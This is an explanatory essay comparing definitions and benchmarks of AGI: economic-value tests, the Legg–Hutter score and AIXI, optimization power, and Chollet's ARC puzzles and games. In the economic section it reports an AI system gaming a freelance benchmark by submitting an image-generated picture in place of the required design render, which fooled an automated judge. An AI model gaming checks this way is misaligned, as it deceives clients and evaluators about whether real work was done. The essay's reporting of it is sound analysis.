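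*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% down into 60% wins and 14% ties. Only the wins count if "outperform" is read literally, but 60% is still "most", so GPT-5.2 Pro arguably met the charter's standard on this set of tasks.

The 44 occupations, though, earn only about $3 trillion of the roughly $10 trillion paid in US wages each year, and the tasks leave out anything that involves talking to people or using a company's own software. The prompts also supply all the necessary background. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to work out more of it, which counts against calling a system that does well on these tasks highly autonomous.

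Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more sharply. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to the required standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In Scale Labs' ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, a difference of one project. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It still fails most of the projects, though the best system a year earlier failed nearly all of them.

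### Why the two results were so far apart

By February 2026, AI had succeeded at three out of four tasks on GDPval but only one in 25 on the Remote Labor Index, though both test paid work. The main reason for the gap is probably that they test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which suit language models. Graders of the Remote Labor Index viewed the results in a web browser, so the index favours work that people can judge by looking or listening and leaves out jobs such as back-end programming. A typical project is to model a pair of earbuds in 3D and animate five of their features. This requires operating design software and noticing when something looks wrong, and AI was much worse at both than at research and writing.

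The standard for success also affects the results. GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time, compared with over 94% for the Remote Labor Index. When graders often disagree, chance moves the results closer to an even split, so a model that is somewhat worse than a professional can still win a fair number of comparisons. Graders are less likely to disagree about obvious failures, such as an animation that doesn't match its voiceover.

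The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so length probably does not help explain the poorer results on the freelance projects, even though these took people four times as long. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished other work in minutes that would take a person hours.

Some of the original gap came from how the testers ran the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. By July the models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise the work and send it back. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must be due to these changes. That matters when measuring how much the models themselves improved, but less when measuring how much paid work they can do, since an employer would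 also give a worker the right software.

Neither score shows whether AI outperforms people at *most* paid work, because that depends on how common each kind of work is. Tests of any kind cover very little of that work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and found that they covered 924 of its 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor sells AI evaluations, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but this gap is so large that the conflict of interest hardly matters.

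### The price problem

Measuring "most economically valuable work" requires weighting different kinds of work. The natural choice is to weight each kind by what people pay for it, but automation changes those prices.

Under this definition, whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the prices used to value work, even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose all the paid work in a country is worth 100 units a year. An AI system takes over work worth 70 units and does it better than people did, and competition drives the price of that work down to a tenth, so it is now worth 7. People still do the other 30 units' worth, so the new total is 37. The system does 70% of economically valuable work at the old prices, which makes it AGI, but only 19% (7 out of 37) at the new prices, which doesn't.

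A more capable system can account for an even smaller share of the value of all work. If AI took over 99 of 100 units of work, each worth 1, and the price of those 99 fell to a thousandth, they would together be worth about 0.1, and the one unit left to people would make up 91% of the total value.

The example assumes that people buy the same amount as before, but they usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. They would have to buy about 4.3 times as much of the AI's work for it to make up half the total again. Demand for software could plausibly grow that much, but demand for tax returns probably could not. The human part may grow as well. If customers spent some of their savings on it and its price rose by half, it would be worth 45 out of 52 units, or 87%. Freelancing shows small signs of such changes. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance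 platform Upwork, projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours.

In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Machines now do the great majority of that work, and farming is about 1% of the US economy. Valued at 1800 prices, most economically valuable work has been done by machines for a long time, but nobody thinks farm machinery brought us close to AGI.

Old prices can make the test too easy, and current prices can make it impossible to pass. It is probably most sensible to use prices from a stated date shortly before the systems in question arrived. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both do roughly this. GDPval multiplies the hours a professional needs for a task by the median wage, and the Remote Labor Index uses the cost of the freelancer's work.

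Mazeika and colleagues also propose "autoflation", the percentage drop in the cost of buying a fixed set of projects when the buyer always chooses the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete each one. In the example above, the cost falls from 100 to 37, so autoflation is 63%. Autoflation handles falling prices better than the AI's share of total spending does, because it rises if the AI's price falls further, whereas the AI's share would shrink.

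Valuing work at the price people charge for it leaves out what the AI costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and the median project in the index had cost $200 when a person did it. Fable 5 failed on more than five projects out of six, so each success would have cost about $950 if it had spent the full $150 on every project. The true figure was lower because most projects finished within the limit. Still, a system can pass the charter's test on quality and fail the survey definitions, which also require it to be cheaper than people.

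### What economic criteria get right, and what they miss

The case for economic criteria is that they concern something people care about and are difficult to fake. Someone who wants to know whether their job is safe can learn more from the Remote Labor Index than from a mathematics score. A developer can raise a model's exam score by training it on exam questions, but a client who pays for a floor plan will notice errors such as a missing door.

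Paid work is easier to game when a benchmark replaces the client. For one architecture project, the brief called for a render of the actual design, but GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model of the design was malformed, which human evaluators could catch by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. Tests of paid work are therefore hard to game only if someone competent checks the results, which is slow and expensive.

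Even a model that succeeds honestly on a benchmark may be unable to do a job. Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. That is less useful than it sounds, since a manager would send back a report with a third of its requirements missing. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

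Instead of using benchmarks, one could wait until employers actually give AI systems the work. Nobody would then have to guess whether a client would be satisfied. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, because businesses had to change their procedures and governments their rules. AI might therefore meet a criterion based on adoption long after it was able to do the work. Adoption also depends on regulation. If one country requires a licensed doctor to make every diagnosis and its neighbour doesn't, the same system could take over diagnosis in the second country and none of it in the first, despite being equally intelligent in both. Adoption seems to provide stronger evidence than tests of ability, which are easier to fake, but it provides that evidence later.

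Physical work is a simpler problem, because the charter includes it and both benchmarks leave it out. If physical work earned 40% of all wages, a system without a body would have to outperform people at five-sixths of the remaining work, measured by wages, to reach half. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, so this part of the gap may be closing too, although working in a simulation is much easier than working on a building site.

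National statistics are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 21%. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks it does well on. They attribute part of this gap to the benchmarks themselves, because testers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

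Delayed adoption probably explains some of the gap too, and measurement error may explain some. Productivity statistics are supposed to correct for falling prices, but statisticians can correct only for prices they observe. If someone stops paying an accountant $300 and uses a free chatbot instead, measured output can fall even if the advice is just as good.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would probably fall if machines were replacing them, but it can also fall for other reasons. The US share has been drifting down since about 1970, and high profits from selling AI chips would lower it further even if the chips replaced no workers. Overall growth is also hard to interpret, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre later does any useful work.

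Toner says some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that might not produce startling economic figures. She finds other signs more helpful, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. That growth would be obvious, but it would probably come long after AI had met the charter's definition.

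## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Economic definitions of AGI depend on what people pay for, and psychological ones depend on how human minds work. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that depended on neither and could apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. They collected about 70 earlier definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists were "mere black boxes containing human parts". For example, defining intelligence as the capacity for abstract thought doesn't explain how to tell when a machine is thinking abstractly.

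In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for the common elements in ten definitions that seemed to them to share an outlook. In all ten, somebody deals with a situation, can do well or badly in it, and doesn't know everything about it beforehand. They put these elements into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

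### From a sentence to a formula

To make this precise, Legg and Hutter borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it deals with. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but this can stand for almost any goal because the environment determines what earns the reward, just as a dog trainer can use the same biscuits to teach sitting or fetching.

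One example is a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

An agent's score combines its results in every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

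- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action after any possible history.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured in bits.
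- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, now usually called the Legg–Hutter score.

$K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. Random digits have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints a trillion of them is about as long as the digits themselves. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so defining $K$ requires first choosing a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that runs all the programs.

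Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Equal weights would also defeat the purpose of the score, which is to compare agents. Hibbard (2008) proved a "no free lunch" theorem for a finite version of the score, showing that with equal weights no agent beats any other on average, because for every environment that rewards a behavior there is another that punishes it.

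Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for expecting simple patterns, and Legg and Hutter wanted their score to do the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

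The weights depend only on how long it takes to describe the environment, and a simple environment is not necessarily an easy one. An enormously complicated environment might give full reward whatever the agent does, in which case doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

The weights in Legg and Hutter's measure also make narrow skill count for almost nothing. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Its weight is then less than one in $10^{300}$, so playing it superbly adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a crude program that just remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence, but perfect performance in any other single complicated setting, such as a hospital, would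 add just as little.

### AIXI and the problem of measurement

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed some years earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and it treats simpler environments as more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

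AIXI performs best on average, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, when the man pulls out a gun and shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if it turns out to be fatal.

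Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in every case. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain that AIXI is not part of any environment it considers, because it is itself uncomputable. It therefore cannot model itself as part of the world, or model another AIXI, although a recent extension of the theory addresses both problems.

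So the Legg–Hutter score is an exact definition but not an operational one. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests.

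A test would probably run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. In 2007, the closest to a working test was the C-Test, in which the test-taker gives the next letter in series such as "a, d, g, j". It rates each question using a computable variant of $K$ that also accounts for running time. People have taken the C-Test and the results looked reasonable, but it covers only prediction, and the answers never affect what happens next.

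So nobody can say what GPT-6 Astra would score. A fair comparison with AIXI would be awkward even in theory. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so its proper counterpart is the method used to train a language model. Comparing it with the finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. They add that a specialised system may well beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks gets broader. Nobody knows how people would score either. Legg and Hutter suspected that we might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses.

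### The choice of reference machine

The most serious technical objection concerns the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, Coins and Maze, whose shortest descriptions are 2 and 3 bits long, giving them weights of 1/4 and 1/8. (Real environments would need far longer descriptions.) Agent A earns 0.9 in Coins and 0.2 in Maze, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. A's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.250.

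On another reference machine, Maze could take 2 bits to describe and Coins 3, even though both agents and both environments are unchanged.

| Reference machine | Weight of Coins | Weight of Maze | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.250 | 0.2375 |
| Alternative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.1625 | 0.2875 |

A is more intelligent on the original machine and B is more intelligent on the alternative. Changing the machine is therefore worse than changing units, because it reverses the ranking. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes every temperature but never changes which of two days was hotter.

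Legg and Hutter knew about the problem. A theorem limits it, since any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. Changing machines can therefore lengthen a description by at most the length of the translator. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a 20-bit translator allows weights to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. The following year, Hibbard argued that the score would be biased unless the choice of machine was restricted in some way.

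Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a series of strongly negative results for a closely related version of the score. In their main construction, they start with any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, and build a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero permanently.

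An AIXI agent that uses this machine will follow the policy unless the rewards for doing so look close to zero. It also never discovers its mistake, because the peculiar environment and the ordinary ones look identical to an agent that always follows the policy. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict a sequence of ones and zeros. If the policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI will also get only a third right, which is worse than random guessing.

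An AIXI built with one reference machine can score as close as you like to the minimum when measured with another. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, there is also a machine on which every policy gets the same score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

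An obvious standard that needs no weights is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent does, because for any given rival one can construct an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival.

Nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural, which makes it hard to exclude these machines as absurd, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines as the ones that other machines imitate most easily, but he found that the mathematics has no stable answer. One could instead require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine, and the requirement might not exclude much. If AIXI is to abandon the silly policy only when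 its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, the translator in one direction needs just 10 bits. Its length in the other direction depends partly on how long it takes to describe the policy, and "do nothing" is very short.

Making the agent explore more can also repair it. Leike and Hutter mention a variant called BayesExp, whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible whichever machine one starts with. But BayesExp has to try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous, and it can satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference. Better exploration also doesn't fix the score, which still depends on the weights.

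Genewein and colleagues now concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that we could use this by picking a machine on which the worlds that interest us have short descriptions. I think this is the most promising reply, though it has a drawback.

This choice brings back a human standard, which the score was meant to avoid. It is like choosing which year's prices to use when valuing work, and in both cases it should be clear who made the choice and why.

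### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposed a simpler measure, which rates a single result instead of averaging over environments. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the idea that a powerful mind steers the world towards outcomes that it ranks highly and that would rarely come about by accident. To measure this, one counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

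$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

The answer is in bits, the unit the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had used to measure selection in the 1950s. Reaching one of the best million outcomes out of a trillion takes about 19.9 bits.

Suppose a driver can choose among eight routes home and takes the second fastest. The fraction of routes at least as good as the one taken is 2/8, which gives a score of 2 bits. A more detailed map that shows every detour through the side streets might divide the six slower routes into 62, making the fraction 2/64 and the score for the same drive 5 bits. If all the slower routes were instead grouped together as "stuck in traffic", there would be only three outcomes and the score would be 0.58 bits.

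One can avoid counting by asking how likely the driver was to do this well without trying. If a person turning at random would end up on one of the two fastest routes a tenth of the time, the drive is worth 3.3 bits on any map. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, prefers this version. But somebody has to decide what would have happened by default, and one reader of the review objected that this is "the entire problem". To know that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, one must already understand what makes tasks difficult. So optimization power has much the same weakness as the Legg–Hutter score, because the result depends on weights that somebody must supply beforehand.

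The measure also uses only the order of preferences. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes gives the same number of bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review tried to correct this by accounting for how much better each outcome is, but then adding a catastrophe that had no chance of happening could make the optimization power arbitrarily low.

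One also needs to know what the agent wanted. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is justified only if it improves predictions. If a coin always lands heads, there is no reason to attribute a desire for heads to it, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

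### What these definitions include and leave out

A goal-based definition applies to any kind of mind, since it depends only on what the agent does. It also has no built-in ceiling. An IQ score compares a person with other people and would be of little use for measuring a machine far more intelligent than any of them, whereas the Legg–Hutter score puts every agent on the same scale.

The formula settles most of the five things a definition has to specify, and does so in an extreme way. It has no comparison group, the tasks are all those a computer could simulate, and the agent has unlimited computing and no help. But the formula produces a score without setting a threshold for AGI or superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a rough guide, placing superintelligence far above AGI without specifying how far.

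The goals can be anything. If an environment rewards agents for shredding library books, the agent that shreds the most gets the highest reward, and one that refuses because it sees the value of libraries gets nothing. Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of what people mean by wisdom, and some would call it part of intelligence. However, Legg and Hutter have a good reason to keep the reward outside the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward would give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

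Under this definition, understanding counts only if it affects what the agent does. Legg and Hutter apply this to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules. If the replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's, Legg and Hutter see no practical reason to care whether anybody in the room understands them. They give a similar answer to Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table. Their approach is reasonable for judging what a machine can do, but it doesn't address whether the machine has a mind.

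A system that understands a great deal but does nothing with it is a harder case for this definition. If a program modelled the world's weather very well but never reported a forecast, its understanding would not raise its Legg–Hutter score. If it did report its forecasts, it would do well in environments that reward accurate prediction. The definition therefore excludes only knowledge that never affects an action, which nobody could detect from the agent's behaviour anyway.

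Including computational resources in the definition is more controversial. Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Yudkowsky's short definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so for him a high number of bits of optimization is not enough. Legg and Hutter think that mentioning resources is either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

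The rat example is persuasive for small differences in the resources used, but less so for very large ones. A program that needed longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move could have a nearly perfect Legg–Hutter score but would be useless. The measure does reward efficient learning, because an agent that learns from fewer mistakes has more time left to collect rewards.

### Competence and intelligence

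*“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* argues against Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition by pointing out that a billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve their goals in a wide range of situations without making them more intelligent. It makes the same point about physical strength, good looks and powerful friends. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt about optimization power, asking what distinguished it from wealth and power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

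This objection can be answered using the formula, but not the sentence. The formula treats money and armies as part of the environment and the agent as only a policy, or way of choosing actions. Scoring Stalin would mean testing his policy in every computable environment, and hardly any of them contain a secret police force that takes his orders. Defenders of the score can therefore say that it rates a way of learning and deciding, and that the billion dollars doesn't affect it.

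This works well in mathematics, where the line between agent and environment is part of the set-up, but that line is harder to draw for real systems. Charm, for example, depends partly on knowing what to say, which belongs to the policy, and partly on having a pleasant face, which doesn't. A model's training is clearly part of the agent, and the office building it works in is clearly part of the environment, but a search engine or a file of its own notes could be counted as either.

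Narrower accounts define intelligence as only part of the ability to achieve goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This makes intelligence a cognitive ability that contributes to the broader ability to achieve goals, which some writers call competence. A surgeon who breaks both hands loses a great deal of competence but no intelligence. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests a rough test: whether something helps an agent choose better plans or mainly helps it carry them out. Knowledge helps an agent choose better plans, while a billion dollars mostly helps it carry them out, although some of the money could also buy an education.

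Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including the maximising of rewards, and prefers a combination of the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from the predictions. The silent weather program has the first of these abilities but not the second. But including the ability to benefit can easily mean counting resources as intelligence again, since a rich farmer can do more about a forecast drought than a poor one with the same forecast.

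Testers can separate cognitive ability from competence by holding either the model or its resources fixed. If two models get the same tools, time and permissions, a difference in their results probably comes from the models. If one model does better after its testers install more software, its competence has risen without any change in its cognitive ability. Such experiments are much easier to run on machines than on people, since nobody can, for example, give two politicians the same army and compare what they achieve.

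## AGI as the ability to learn new things efficiently

Testing two models with the same tools and time shows which does better, but not whether each one worked the task out from a few examples or practised it millions of times. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

### How developers buy skill

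Chollet objects that developers can give a program as much skill at a known task as they like, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice at any one video game, it could master that game because its store would always contain a close match, but it would still be useless at any other game.

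OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the 100 or more characters.

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that could have been used to learn something else. But if programmers supplied a machine's strategy, Chollet says, its play shows their intelligence rather than its own. Some people accuse critics of raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters a new task. Chollet replies, on the same grounds, that no single skill could ever have shown that a machine was intelligent.

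### The definition and its parts

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Leaving out some details, a system's score on one task is

$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope.

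- **Scope** is the set of tasks that count, together with the value of doing well at each. Somebody has to choose both. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people.
- **Priors** are whatever the system already knows about the task before it starts learning it. Irrelevant knowledge costs almost nothing.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives while learning and doesn't already have. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.
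- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the simplest strategy that worked in practice has to change before it works in the test. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is "yes if positive", which fails if the next number, −0.1, turns out to be a "yes".

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, play a new card game, and each wins 60% of its games against the same opponent. A learned the game in 20 rounds and B in 20,000. C has never practised, because a programmer wrote its whole strategy. The numbers below are invented. Priors and experience are measured as fractions of the information in the shortest program that plays this well, and experience can exceed 1 because lessons repeat.

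| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are equally good at the game, but A is four times as intelligent on this task. The table overstates B's score, since little in the test would be new to B after 20,000 rounds. C scores zero because it never had to adapt.

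Like the Legg–Hutter score, Chollet's score cannot be calculated exactly and does not account for computing or energy use, although Chollet says these could be added.

The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. The doubt is reasonable, because if two doctors diagnose equally well, their patients have little reason to care that one took twice as long to qualify. Efficiency becomes important when the work changes in ways the doctors weren't prepared for. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for building more flexible systems, not that it is the one true definition.

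### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

It is hard to tell how much a language model or an adult already knows about a given task. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and designed a test that is meant to require very little. The test is meant to rely only on what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, for instance that objects persist when hidden, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes behave.

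The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, for example, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the result at the right size. Chollet's original evidence that people could do this came from three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, which the organisers tested on more than 400 untrained people. The average solving time was five minutes, up from about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

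ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, also holds competitions. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 solved 24% of the puzzles, and the best in 2026 solved 91.25%.

Some of the progress on the grid puzzles probably came from practice on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper for the puzzles' third version, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times over. The foundation believes that leading models had such practice, whether or not anyone intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, when given a puzzle as bare numbers, called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned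 neither colours nor ARC.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go", and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones.

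To set the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to, because as many as eight of the ten people could have failed a given game. To score a machine on a level, the organisers take roughly the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, divide that by the machine's number, and square the result. A machine that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

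| Model | Results from | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are from Faisal's report on that month's ARC Prize results. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had given 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.)

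Because of the squaring, a model could finish a level inefficiently and get almost no credit, so the launch scores understate how well the models did. Nine months later, the best models were matching the human baseline, which is very fast progress.

### What the set-up contributes

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, whereas the adapted set-up keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

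Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the surrounding software (the "harness"). That seems too strong, because a weak model would still score badly with the same software, which contains no hints about the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper objects mainly to harnesses that people build with these games in mind, since the score then partly measures the builders' intelligence. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. This objection hardly applies to Astra's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning, because that is useful for almost any long task. The standard set-up is still better for comparing companies, because it treats every model the same way.

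Human design matters more in the competition entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then saves the confirmed and discarded rules in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

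### Whether a perfect score meets the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It counts ARC-AGI-3 as beaten when a system matches the human baseline on games it hasn't seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra has done that in the adapted set-up, but the test samples only one kind of skill. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, so success doesn't show that a model could learn a trade that takes a person two years to learn.

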